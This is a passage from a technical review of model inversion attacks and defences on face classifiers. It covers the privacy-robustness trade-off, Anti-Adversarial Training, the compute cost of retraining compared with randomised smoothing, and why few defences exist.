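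Later experiments show that the loss of accuracy varies widely. Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods on ResNet-152 in *Confidently Wrong*, and test accuracy fell by 1.6 to 5.8 points on FaceScrub and by 4.1 to 16.4 points on CelebA. Low-rank feature filtering lost the least on FaceScrub and the most on CelebA. Mixup even raised the test accuracy of a FaceScrub DenseNet-121, from 97.11% to 97.75%, while PPA's attack accuracy fell from 90.06% to 17.20%. Part of that fall may reflect a failed search by the attack, but defeating the standard attack clearly doesn't require a loss of accuracy.

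### Visible features and robustness

Torp and colleagues propose that protecting a model against inversion makes it less adversarially robust. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that image classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, which a tiny change to an image can erase or fake. A model that relies on visible features instead is harder to fool, because the change has to be larger. It should also be easier to invert, because the features that raise its score are the ones that make a face recognisable.

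Mejia and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training allowed low-resolution inversion attacks to succeed where they had previously failed. Torp and colleagues also cite evidence from other areas of privacy, such as findings that robust models are often more vulnerable to membership inference. Studies disagree about whether differentially private training makes models easier to fool.

To test their idea, Torp and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if none of the four can change the model's answer. The usual test allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, but nearly every model scored zero on it, with or without a defence. The researchers therefore used much smaller limits. These are the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, with PPA as the inversion attack:

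| Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.0025 | At 0.0005 | At 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% | 12.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 12.1% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 0.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| AT-AT | 93.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.9% |

(The undefended model's robust accuracy can exceed its test accuracy because AutoAttack ran on a different set of 1,024 images.)

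The models that resist inversion best are also the easiest to fool with small changes to an image. However, the changes measured are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file (about 0.0039), so a file at the model's own resolution can't record them. An attacker who can change pixels by 8/255 already fools the undefended model every time. The measurements therefore help show which features a model relies on, but they are weak evidence that a defence makes the model less secure in practice.

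Torp and colleagues then fitted an equation to 18 models: undefended ones and ones trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. If $\mu$ is the expected attack accuracy, $A$ the test accuracy and $R$ the robust accuracy at each limit, the equation is

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2R_{0.0025}+\beta_3R_{0.0005}+\beta_4R_{0.00001}.$$

The fit was very close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of about four points. Test accuracy added almost nothing once the equation included robust accuracy.

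The researchers used the coefficients to estimate how much robust accuracy fell with each one-point reduction in attack accuracy. The loss was 0.31 points at 0.0025, 5.4 points at 0.0005 and 0.91 points at 0.00001. These estimates assume that the other measures stay the same, and the 5.4 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 58.3. The estimates match the slope of the fitted curve at an attack accuracy of 50%, so they don't apply to large reductions. At 5.4 points of loss per point of reduction, TL-DMI's 69-point reduction in the table would mean losing more than 370 points of robust accuracy, but the actual loss was 90 points, or 1.3 per point.

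MID's random noise probably distorts the fit as well. On a CelebA ResNet-152 with MID, each of AutoAttack's four attacks alone left accuracy at 72% to 73% at the smallest limit, but the model classified only 57.4% of images correctly under all four. The noise makes the model misclassify different images on each run, and AutoAttack counts every such mistake as a successful attack.

### Anti-Adversarial Training

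A correlation across three defences can't show that non-robust features cause the protection. Torp and colleagues therefore designed Anti-Adversarial Training (AT-AT) to increase a model's reliance on them directly. Ordinary adversarial training alters a photograph of Anna until the model mistakes her for Ben, then teaches the model that the altered picture still shows Anna. AT-AT teaches it that the altered picture shows Ben. Since the face still looks like Anna's, the model can get the answer right only by using the invisible pattern. The full objective is

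$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(\theta,x+\delta,y')\Big],\qquad y'\neq y,$$

where $y'$ is a randomly chosen wrong label, $\delta$ is the alteration and $\mathcal S$ limits its size. The ordinary loss stays in because invisible patterns alone don't give competitive accuracy on faces.

For the causal test, the researchers trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub, adding the extra term to a randomly chosen half. PPA's attack accuracy was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it.

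Random assignment shows that the extra term caused the drop, but not how it did so. The model may still learn visible features through the ordinary loss. A faint pattern that turns any face into "Ben" also resembles one of Trap-MID's triggers, so the attacker's search could simply find that pattern more easily than Ben's real features. However, AT-AT withstood the adapted versions of PPA that overcame Trap-MID on FaceScrub, which supports Torp and colleagues' explanation.

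Their figures offer little support for their claim that the loss of robustness is adjustable. The smallest weight they report, $\lambda=0.01$, already lowered attack accuracy to 9.9% and robust accuracy at 0.0005 to zero. At $\lambda=0.15$, attack accuracy was 7.1%, and test accuracy had fallen from 93.6% to 89.9%.

### Predicting other defences

Eighteen models are few for an equation with five coefficients, so a better test is whether it predicts new ones. Torp and colleagues did not expect it to work for defences that disrupt the attacker's gradients, such as negative label smoothing. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* tested it on 32 models that the original fit had left out. They included these defences, MIDRE, Mixup and two strengths of adversarial training. Smith and colleagues first applied the original equation, then refitted it to 16 models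 of the original four kinds and changed how they measured leakage:

| Equation | Attack | Evaluation classifier | Pseudo-$R^2$ on new models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | standard | standard | 0.317 | 34 points |
| Refitted | standard | standard | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Refitted | adapted | standard | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Refitted | standard | robust | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Refitted | adapted | robust | 0.740 | 16 points |

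Smith and colleagues conclude that poor measurement had hidden a general relationship. The improvement from adapted attacks supports this conclusion, because the researchers changed only the attack's loss and step size. The improvement from the robust classifier is harder to interpret. Eight of the 32 models were adversarially trained, and their robust accuracy at 0.0025 was between 63% and 89%, while no other model exceeded 29%. Models this far from the rest can have a large effect on the fit. With the standard classifier, these eight leaked much less than the equation predicted. The robust classifier, which was also adversarially trained, raised their scores.

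FaceNet distances don't confirm that these models leak more. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, even the version of PPA whose reconstructions were closest to the real photographs produced less faithful faces from the two adversarially trained models than from the undefended one.

Refitting also changed the coefficients. The one for the smallest limit was 4.39 in the original equation but negative in all four refitted ones, which would mean that better privacy goes with *more* robustness. Robust accuracy at that limit is nearly the same as test accuracy for most models, so the equation can't reliably separate their effects. The general link between robustness and leakage has better support than any particular estimate of the trade-off.

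### Gradient alignment

Smith and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the link. An attacker who searches with a generator can change a face only in directions the generator can produce. If the target model's gradient points towards an invisible pattern of pixels, most of it doesn't help the search. Earlier research had found that robust models tend to have gradients that follow visible structure, such as the outline of the eyes and mouth. A face generator can produce such changes, so more of the gradient helps the attacker.

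In 2025, Peng, Han and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the image and $P_x$ projects it onto the directions available to the generator at image $x$, the alignment score is

$$\cos\phi=\frac{\lVert P_xg\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means the generator can follow the gradient completely. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, Smith and colleagues measured scores of 0.144 without a defence, 0.420 with mild adversarial training, 0.034 with TL-DMI and 0.021 with AT-AT, as the explanation predicts.

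Across all the models, however, alignment predicted leakage much less well than robust accuracy did. The pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.244 on the models used for fitting and 0.085 on the others. Trap-MID had the lowest alignment in the FaceScrub comparison, at 0.011, yet the adapted attack usually succeeded against it. The fit is weak partly because researchers compute the score along the path of a particular attack, and a search with a different loss would follow a different path. The score may help explain why an attack succeeds but still be a poor measure of what the model leaks.

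### Evidence for cheaper protection

*Confidently Wrong* challenges the idea that privacy requires a large loss of robustness. Zhang and colleagues measure how many points of robust accuracy a defence loses for each point by which it lowers PPA's attack accuracy. At a limit of 0.0005, Mixup lost between 0.12 and 0.28 points in four combinations of dataset and architecture, while AT-AT lost between 1.30 and 1.78 in three of them. They left out the fourth because AT-AT lowered attack accuracy by less than ten points. On a FaceScrub ResNet-152, for instance, Mixup reduced robust accuracy from 84.7% to 75.6% and attack accuracy by 75 points.

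Mixup's trade-off looks worse at a limit of 0.0025, where its robust accuracy was zero in every combination. Zhang and colleagues gave no figure for the trade-off there because the undefended models' robust accuracy was already low. But the undefended DenseNet-121 models had robust accuracy of 26.0% on FaceScrub and 18.7% on CelebA, so mixup lost 0.36 and 0.49 points of robust accuracy, respectively, for each point of attack accuracy it removed.

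The ratio of robustness lost to privacy gained also depends on Mixup's disputed attack scores, because the same loss of robustness gives less privacy if a better attack succeeds more often. In Smith and colleagues' FaceScrub results for ResNet-152, a Mixup model trained with weaker mixing had a robust accuracy of 78.9% at 0.0005, compared with 85.3% for the undefended model. By the same formula, Mixup's ratio was 0.19 under standard PPA but about 1.0 under the adapted attack, while AT-AT's went from 1.1 to 0.9, so Mixup no longer had an advantage. Nobody has made the same comparison for the stronger mixing in *Confidently Wrong*.

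MIDRE is better evidence that a defence can protect a model with little loss of accuracy or robustness, because it still helped after the attack changed. On the same dataset and architecture, test accuracy fell by only 0.2 points and robust accuracy at 0.0005 by 0.3. On CelebA, however, MIDRE lowered the same architecture's robust accuracy by 13 points and also lowered its test accuracy. MIDRE can also make a model overconfident about strangers, which neither measure captures. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can protect a model without a corresponding loss of robustness.

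### Robust outputs and robust parameters

Robust Privacy, the output-side defence that returns a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, seems to contradict this account. The vote makes a classifier more robust, yet Jin and colleagues found that it also hindered a label-only attack.

The conflict disappears when we distinguish the information in the parameters from the information in the outputs. Adversarial training changes the parameters so that the model relies more on visible features, which an attacker who has the parameters can use. Randomised smoothing leaves the parameters unchanged and gets its robustness from the vote. The vote hides the label changes that guide BREP-MI, but an attacker with the parameters can bypass it. Torp and colleagues fitted their equation to white-box attacks, so it doesn't predict how well a label-only attack will work.

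Label smoothing, despite the similar name, changes the parameters, which is why Struppek and colleagues could find an effect on white-box attacks.

A provider could also combine the two routes to robustness by training the network on noisy images, so that it makes fewer mistakes on the noisy copies. This training would change the network's parameters, and if Torp and colleagues are right, it could make the network easier to invert for anyone who obtained those parameters. Jin and colleagues tested only attackers who see labels, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

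## What retraining costs, and when it exceeds the cost of protecting outputs

Retraining a model to defend it takes time and money, apart from any effect on accuracy and robustness. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the data-poisoning defence LPA, call retraining "impractical for large-scale, well-established models" and give this as a main reason for altering outputs instead. They assume this and give no training time or price. Their own experiments used classifiers for handwritten digits, small pictures and 100 faces, all of which take little time or money to retrain.

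To retrain a model, the owner needs the training data or something close to it. The owner pays for a training run and for any extra work the defence adds to it. Most defences have settings to tune, which means more runs. The owner then has to test the new model before relying on it, and it may make more mistakes than the old one for as long as it is in use.

*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) defines training overhead as the total training cost of a defended model divided by that of an undefended one. The total includes any extra networks the defence needs, but not models trained only for comparison. This ratio is useful to an owner who is about to train a model anyway. If the model is already in service, the owner has to repeat the whole training run, even when the ratio is 1.

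### The cost of one run

Two studies each timed the training of a VGG16 classifier on 27,018 CelebA photographs. Liu and Chen trained most models for 50 epochs on an RTX A6000 graphics card, while Ho and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on an RTX A5000, so the times are comparable only within a column.

| Defence | Liu and Chen | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 min | 35 min |
| MID | 15 min | – |
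| BiDO | 16 min | 55 min |
| Negative label smoothing | 35 min | – |
| TL-DMI | – | 24 min |
| Trap-MID | 75 min | – |

Other networks take longer, but not by much. The slowest in Ho and colleagues' comparison, FaceNet64, took four and a half hours to train without a defence. At this scale, the claim that retraining is impractical is wrong for a single run.

MID adds one small layer and a term to the loss, which made no measurable difference to training time. BiDO has to compare every pair of images in each batch, at several layers. Ho and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.55 for BiDO, compared with about 1.07 in Liu and Chen's test. Neither paper explains the difference. Liu and Chen's undefended model took 18 seconds per epoch and Ho and colleagues' took 11, so a slow step such as loading images may have hidden some of BiDO's extra work in Liu and Chen's test.

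Negative label smoothing changes only the labels, which adds almost no computation. Training with it took 35 minutes because Liu and Chen followed its published schedule of 100 epochs, twice as many as for the other models.

TL-DMI makes training faster because it freezes the early layers. A training step consists of a forward pass, which computes the prediction, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes roughly twice as long. Frozen layers still need the forward pass but not the backward one. If they account for a share $f$ of the network's computation, the overhead is therefore about

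$$\frac{1+2(1-f)}{3}=1-\frac{2f}{3}.$$

Ho and colleagues measured ratios of 0.69 for VGG16, 0.47 for IR152 and 0.88 for FaceNet64. By this formula, the frozen layers account for about 46% of the computation in VGG16, 80% in IR152 and 18% in FaceNet64. In VGG16 they hold a smaller share of the parameters, 17%, because early layers apply each parameter at many positions in the image.

Mixup and random erasing alter the training images with a little arithmetic and need no extra passes. Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup partly because it requires no auxiliary data, additional loss function or change of architecture.

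### Defences that multiply the work

Training with Trap-MID took five times as long as ordinary training, although Liu and Chen describe it in their abstract as having no "large computational overhead". For each batch, the defender updates the discriminator, the triggers and the classifier in turn. Each update needs two forward and backward passes, either both through one network or one through the classifier and one through the discriminator, which have the same architecture. Each batch therefore needs six passes instead of one, which roughly matches the measured time. Liu and Chen suggest computing the triggers in advance, with fewer steps, to reduce the overhead.

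The abstract compares Trap-MID with the earlier decoy defences, NetGuard and Data-Centric Defense, but Liu and Chen timed neither because the code was unavailable. NetGuard's extra computation comes from a second classifier and simulated attacks. *MIBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that most attacks take around 100 seconds per class. At that rate, simulating one attack on each of the two classifiers would take only a few minutes, so protecting one person with NetGuard might take less computing time than Trap-MID. Protecting all 1,000 people would take about 56 hours of simulated attacks, if NetGuard could protect that many.

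Data-Centric Defense quadruples the number of images in each protected class. If those classes contain a share $p$ of the original images, an epoch has $1+3p$ times as many images. Protecting one person in a thousand therefore adds about 0.3% to the training time, while protecting everyone quadruples it. This estimate leaves out the added work of shaping the loss around the decoys, which the defender also has to do.

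AT-AT, the experimental method that trains a model to rely on non-robust features, searches for a small alteration to each training image. Torp and colleagues used three to five search steps, whereas ordinary adversarial training typically uses ten. Training a ResNet-18 on CelebA took 2.14 hours with AT-AT and 3.10 hours with adversarial training. Torp and colleagues give no time for an undefended model, but each search step requires another forward and backward pass, so AT-AT probably takes several times as long as training without a defence.

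The main burden of differentially private training is computing a separate gradient for every photograph. A simple implementation keeps the gradients for a whole batch in memory at once. For a batch of 64 and a network with 16.8 million parameters, that is more than a billion numbers, or about 4.3 gigabytes. The method can also force a change of architecture. Jin and colleagues had to replace their network's batch normalisation layers, which mix information from all the images in a batch, before they could compute gradients for single images. They don't report how long the training took.

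### Searching for settings

A defender rarely knows the right settings in advance. BiDO, for example, has two weights, one for its input penalty and one for its label term. According to Ho and colleagues, its designers searched input weights from 0.01 to 0.2, with label weights 5 to 50 times as large.

Small changes to these weights can greatly affect accuracy. With an input weight of 0.05 and a label weight of 0.5, Ho and colleagues' classifier reached a test accuracy of 80.35%. Accuracy fell to 76.46% when they raised the label weight to 0.6, and to 73.69% when they lowered it to 0.4. With an input weight of 1.0 and a label weight of 0.5, accuracy was only 23.27%, which shows that a bad choice of weights can ruin the model. Ho and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and they report only one accuracy for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

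The best settings for one network may not suit another. *From Head to Tail* (2025), a paper about a black-box attack, tested defences on two architectures, MobileNetV2 and Swin Transformer. The weights for BiDO differed fivefold between the two, and the factor for negative label smoothing differed twofold. Both smoothing factors, −0.001 and −0.0005, were far weaker than the −0.05 that Struppek and colleagues used. Torp and colleagues list eight different sets of settings for AT-AT across seven combinations of dataset and architecture, and the limit on the size of the alterations varies fiftyfold between them.

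Suppose an owner tries five values for each of BiDO's two weights, or 25 combinations. At Ho and colleagues' 55 minutes per run, the search takes about 23 hours on one graphics card.

A setting that preserves accuracy may not protect anyone, so the owner also has to attack each candidate. One attack takes about two hours, assuming *MIBench*'s 100 seconds per person and 75 target people, as in many of Torp and colleagues' tests. Attacking all 25 candidates takes 52 hours, more than twice as long as training them. The owner can save time by first discarding the settings with poor accuracy. These figures come from different hardware, so the comparison is only rough.

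Trap-MID's protection varies between runs, so Liu and Chen trained their main models five times, which increased the computation needed. They lacked the computing power for a full grid search, but they did tune the trigger strength separately for each of three high-resolution architectures.

A strong defence can also take longer to test. Against an undefended model, the label-only attack BREP-MI needed 553 rounds of random sampling to find a starting face for each of 1,000 people. Against a model defended with Trap-MID, it had found starting faces for only 942 after 820,000 rounds.

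Researchers face a larger version of the same problem because they compare many defences. Torp and colleagues estimate that their experiments caused about 1,200 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. Attack time grows with the number of people targeted, so they cut attack time on CelebA by more than 90% by targeting 75 people instead of 1,000. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith and colleagues reused Torp and colleagues' trained models to limit the computational and environmental impact of their own experiments. An owner who adopts one defence for one model would use far less computation.

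### Accuracy, validation and access to the data

A less accurate model gives more wrong answers for as long as it is in use. Zhang and colleagues report that Mixup lowered test accuracy by at most 4.1 points. If a service answers a million queries a day about people it was trained to recognise, a 4.1-point loss means 41,000 more wrong answers daily. For many owners, this would matter more than a day of computing. Output-side defences can lower accuracy too, so the comparison depends on the methods and settings.

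A retrained model also needs new validation that covers more than test accuracy. Some defences make a model overconfident about strangers, so the operator of a face-recognition door would have to choose a new confidence threshold and test the system on people who are not enrolled. In a regulated use such as medical diagnosis, the new model might need approval again. None of the papers discussed here measures the cost of revalidation, although it could exceed all the others for a well-established system. An owner who alters the outputs instead also has to test them, but can return to the old system by switching the defence off.

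An owner who has deleted the training photographs, or who bought the model from a supplier, may be unable to retrain it. Some output-side defences also need data that the owner may not have. LPA needs the private training data to compute its changes to the scores, and Stealthy Shield Defense (SSD) needs validation photographs of each person. Robust Privacy, which returns a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, can run with only the finished model, but the owner needs some labelled photographs to choose the amount of noise.

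### When protecting outputs costs more

Robust Privacy avoids retraining but adds computation to every query. With 100 noisy copies, the provider runs the model 100 times instead of once. More copies improve both accuracy and protection, so a provider has a reason not to use fewer. Jin and colleagues don't report how much time the copies add.

The two kinds of cost are easier to compare when both are counted in forward passes. Let $n$ be the number of training images, $E$ the number of epochs, $s$ the number of settings the owner tries and $N$ the number of noisy copies. If a training step costs as much as three forward passes, the number of queries after which smoothing has cost more than retraining is

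$$Q=\frac{3\,n\,E\,s}{N-1}.$$

Training on 27,018 CelebA images for 100 epochs takes about as much compute as 8.1 million forward passes. Smoothing with 100 copies adds 99 passes to each query, so after about 82,000 queries it has used more compute than one retraining run. The table also includes VGGFace2, a larger dataset for which Ho and colleagues list 3.31 million images and 100 epochs.

| Retraining | Forward passes | Break-even, 100 copies | Break-even, 10 copies |
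|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, one run | 8.1 million | 82,000 queries | 900,000 queries |
| CelebA, 25 settings | 203 million | 2 million queries | 23 million queries |
| VGGFace2, one run | 993 million | 10 million queries | 110 million queries |

At an office where 1,000 employees each pass a face-recognition door four times a day, smoothing with 100 copies would use more total compute than a single CelebA training run after about a month of working days, and more than the 25-setting search after about two years. A web service with a million queries a day would reach the first point in two hours and the second in two days.

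Retraining and protecting outputs both take little computing time in absolute terms for a classifier of this size. Ho and colleagues' undefended VGG16 trained at a speed equivalent to about 7,600 forward passes per second. At that speed, the 99 extra passes per smoothed query take about 13 milliseconds, so a million smoothed queries add 3.6 hours of computing. One 100-epoch training run takes 18 minutes.

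The calculation assumes that the model is already in service, that retraining has no overhead, and that queries and training images are the same size and run equally efficiently. Overhead raises the break-even point in proportion, so a single run of Trap-MID, which takes five times as much computing, would break even at about 410,000 queries. For an owner who has not yet trained the model, only the extra computing counts. TL-DMI takes less computing than ordinary training, so in that case smoothing always takes more than TL-DMI.

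The calculation also leaves out testing, which can take more computation than either defence. If BREP-MI needs as many queries against a smoothed model with 100 copies as against an ordinary one (10,000 to 16,000 per person), attacking 100 people takes 100 to 160 million forward passes, as much computation as 12 to 20 training runs. Jin and colleagues did this for ten noise levels. An owner who chooses the noise level by testing it against an attack therefore still needs the computation for a search.

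Other output-side defences need much less computation per query. SSD runs the classifier once and then solves a small optimisation problem on the scores, so its total computation may never exceed that of retraining at any realistic number of queries. The break-even point matters mainly for defences that run the model many times per query.

*Isolation and Induction* (2023) makes a similar comparison for model stealing. Its defence increased training time on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 12.15, from 156 to 1,892 seconds for ten epochs, but the protected model answered queries up to 25.4 times as fast as models with the competing defences. The paper justifies the longer training by asserting, without measurements, that hosted models spend far more time answering queries than training. The CelebA example suggests that this is true of any busy service with a model of that size.

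### Very large models and fine-tuning

A larger network raises the cost of each training step and each noisy copy in the same proportion, so model size does not appear in the break-even formula. A larger model does increase what the owner has to pay before the retrained model answers its first query.

Retraining a very large model can be prohibitively expensive. Suppose that training one takes $10^{26}$ operations, a figure assumed only for illustration. One forward pass through a ResNet-152 takes roughly $2\times10^{10}$ operations, so the 8.1 million passes in the CelebA example take about $2\times10^{17}$. The large model's training run is about 500 million times as large. Even a 5% overhead on it would take as many operations as 25 million runs of the face classifier, and almost no one could afford a search over 25 full runs. Zhou and colleagues' claim can therefore be right about very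 large models and still be wrong about the classifiers on which researchers test these defences.

Fine-tuning takes less compute than training from scratch, and most of the retraining-based defences discussed here already rely on it. Smith and colleagues note that most defences fully fine-tune a publicly pre-trained model on the private data. Torp and colleagues started from public ImageNet weights, and Ho and colleagues started most of their networks from ImageNet or a large public collection of celebrity faces. The reported hours therefore leave out the original public training, which someone else had already done. An owner whose model was built the same way can go back to the public weights and repeat only the training on private data.

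Freezing layers reduces the computation further. If every image passes through the frozen layers in every epoch, the saving is at most two thirds by the formula for TL-DMI. But if the owner doesn't randomly alter the images, the frozen layers always give the same output for each photograph, so the owner can compute it once and store it. In the CelebA example, the frozen layers would then need 27,018 forward passes in total, about 300 times fewer than a full training run, though the few remaining layers would still need training. This works only if the public network already extracts suitable features. When Ho and colleagues left just 2.1 million parameters of an ImageNet network trainable, it recognised fewer than a third of the test faces.

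Fine-tuning the model already in service would be simpler still, but it doesn't suit every defence. TL-DMI needs early layers that have never been trained on the private photographs, and in a finished model they usually have been. NetGuard does start from the existing target model. The timings and attack scores for MID and BiDO come from models trained with the defence throughout their training on private data, so they don't show whether adding it for a few epochs at the end would remove what a model has already learned.

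## Why there are few defences

Researchers often describe defence as the weaker side of model inversion research. In *CALoR*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) call the development of defences "relatively backward" compared with the latest attacks. Zhou and colleagues conclude in their survey that defences "have not kept pace". Yet *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced the attack AlignMI, refers to "many studies" on defence. Both descriptions can be true if many defences exist but few of them work.

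### Counting attacks and defences

In a survey that runs to April 2026, Fang and colleagues list 21 attacks on deep image classifiers and 18 defences for image models. Sorted by year of formal publication, which is sometimes later than the preprint, they divide as follows:

| Year | Attacks | Defences | Retraining-based defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
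| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2026 (to April) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 18 | 11 |

For image classifiers, defences are no longer few compared with attacks. Up to 2023, attacks outnumbered defences by 15 to 9, but since then there have been 9 new defences and 6 new attacks.

Both lists are incomplete. The list of defences leaves out MIDRE, Data-Centric Defense and the data-poisoning method LPA, and Zhang and colleagues proposed Mixup as a defence only in November 2026. The list of attacks leaves out five methods that train an inversion network on the target model's scores, which Fang and colleagues discuss separately. They also include a preprint only if it improves on the best existing results or extends inversion to a new task or kind of data, so a useful defence that does neither can be left out.

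The next table groups the same survey's methods by the attacker's access and the type of data. The figures for text and graphs come from counting the papers that Fang and colleagues discuss.

| Target and access | Attacks | Retraining-based defences | Output-side defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, white-box | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Image model, black-box or label-only | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Text model | 20 | 3 | 1 |
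| Graph model | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Two attacks appear in both image rows because each has a white-box and a black-box version. The retraining-based defences appear in both because they should work whatever access the attacker has. Three of the 18 image defences (SplitNoPeek, ResSFL and Crafter) protect the intermediate features that a device sends to a server when the two jointly run or train a network. The other 15 are for ordinary classifiers.

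For an owner who can't retrain, the table has no defence against an attacker who has the parameters. This gap is due more to a limit of output-side methods than to neglect, since such an attacker can skip the output step. The owner's remaining option is to keep the parameters secret. For models on phones and other devices, Zhou and colleagues suggest a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that runs the model without exposing its parameters. They still list extraction of the parameters as a risk.

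Owners who can't retrain also have few defences to choose from against label-only attacks. Of the output-side defences discussed above, only Stealthy Shield Defense and Robust Privacy greatly reduced the success of such an attack.

The gap between attacks and defences is largest for text models, with 20 attacks and four defences. Part of this gap comes from how inversion is defined. Fang and colleagues include training-data extraction, in which someone prompts a language model until it repeats memorised text, whereas Zhou and colleagues treat this as a related but separate problem. Zhou and colleagues also list several text defences that Fang and colleagues leave out.

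### Better public generators

One explanation for the shortage is that attackers benefit from every improvement in public image generators, while a deployed model stays the same. The history of the attacks supports this. Attackers moved from their own low-resolution generators to StyleGAN, and some newer attacks use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. DiffMI, a 2026 attack in Zhou and colleagues' survey, uses a ready-made diffusion model to reconstruct faces from a face-recognition system's embeddings, without any training for the particular target.

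Improvements to attacks also spread easily. LOMMA, PPDG-MI and AlignMI are add-ons that work with other attacks, so each strengthens several methods at once. A new retraining-based defence protects only the models that owners train or fine-tune after it appears.

Newer attacks don't always succeed, however. Zhou and colleagues cite a test of low-rank feature filtering against IF-GMI. On a FaceScrub classifier, the defence lowered attack accuracy from 82.2% to 13.0%, while test accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.1%. The defence had to compress the features strongly to work this well, and with 512 dimensions, attack accuracy was still 77.8%. Attacks can also improve without a change to the generator, as they did in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*.

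Better generators can explain why defences become less effective over time, but not why researchers would publish fewer of them. A stronger attack that breaks existing defences gives researchers a reason to design new ones, and defences have outnumbered attacks since 2024.

### The cost of testing

A defence paper usually needs more trained models than an attack paper. Yu and colleagues tested CALoR with four kinds of target network, two face datasets and seven attacks. To compare five defences in every combination, researchers would have to train 40 models and run 280 attacks. They would need only eight models and 56 runs to compare the seven attacks on undefended networks.

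New defences also raise questions that take more models to answer. CALoR combines a low-rank last layer with a second stage of training that makes the model slightly less confident about the private photographs. If $\hat y$ is the probability the model gives to the right person, the loss in this stage is

$$\mathcal L = a\,\hat y^{\,b}\log \hat y,$$

with positive constants $a$ and $b$. The loss is lowest at $\hat y = e^{-1/b}$, which is about 0.90 for $b=10$. Attackers push the score towards 1, and Yu and colleagues reason that this takes them past the scores of real photographs. They trained a series of classifiers with different levels of confidence and found that PPA and PLG-MI did worse against the less confident ones. Struppek and colleagues had found that positive label smoothing, which also lowers confidence, makes a model *easier* to invert. To find out which difference between the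 methods matters, researchers would have to train both kinds of model under the same conditions and attack them in the same way.

A university laboratory can do the computing. Retraining a face classifier often takes less than an hour, and Smith and colleagues set up most of their training and attacks to fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Getting many methods to run properly and tuning each one fairly probably takes more effort. This may slow research on defences, but such research has still grown recently.

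### Code, checkpoints and incentives

Missing code makes fair comparisons harder, and it kept Liu and Chen from timing the earlier decoy defences. Access to trained models (checkpoints) saves even more work than access to code. Smith and colleagues could reuse checkpoints from Torp and colleagues' study, but all three had co-written that study, so this doesn't show that an outside group could get them.

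Access to code is improving. Yu and colleagues released the code for CALoR, and Smith and colleagues released theirs for the adapted attacks. The benchmark *MIBench* includes both attacks and defences. Fang and colleagues maintain a toolbox for attacks, which helps researchers run attacks more than reproduce rival defences. It is hard to say how much of an obstacle access to code still is without a count of how many of the 18 image defences have working code and published checkpoints.

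Research incentives may also favour attacks, because researchers can demonstrate an attack with successful reconstructions, whereas to support a defence they have to argue that other attacks would fail too. But some research groups work on both. Judging by the authors' names, four groups account for at least eight of the 21 image attacks and six of the 18 defences. For example, Struppek's group published the attack PPA and the defence negative label smoothing, and Peng's group published the defence BiDO and the attacks PPDG-MI and AlignMI.

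In graph research, defences are often additions to attack papers. At least six of the seven graph defences that Fang and colleagues discuss come from papers that also propose an attack. Researchers have usually tested such a defence against the attack in the same paper, but if the attack is their main result, they have little reason to look for ways round the defence. The equal numbers of attacks and defences for graphs may therefore make protection look better studied than it is.

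### Beyond face classifiers

Most evidence about image defences comes from faces. Zhou and colleagues list 14 face datasets that researchers use in inversion studies but only three of medical images, all chest X-rays. In their table of the drawbacks of defences, the results in all six image entries come from CelebA or FaceScrub.

Faces are convenient to study because public photographs are plentiful, each class is one person, and a classifier can check whether a reconstruction has the right identity. In a medical classifier, a class is usually a disease. The standard attack may do less harm there, because a typical pneumonia X-ray reveals little about any one patient. Attacks that reconstruct a particular patient's image are a greater risk to hospitals, and a defence that hides the typical member of a class may not prevent them.

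Inversion attacks on text models often start from a sentence's embedding, which a service computes to search for similar sentences. The attacker collects ordinary sentences, gets their embeddings from the service and trains a language model to turn each embedding back into its sentence. The trained model can then reconstruct a stranger's sentence from a leaked embedding. Fang and colleagues also describe a version that never queries the service. The attacker needs only a small set of leaked pairs of sentences and embeddings to train an imitation of the service's encoder.

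Some text defences seem to work well with little computation. One replaces the first number in every embedding with a code for the sentence's language. Zhou and colleagues report that this lowered the overlap between reconstructed and original sentences from 61.6 to 4.7 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100, without making search less accurate. It was far less effective on multilingual encoders. An attacker who trained on the altered embeddings would lose only one number from each, so the defence may not stop an adaptive attack.

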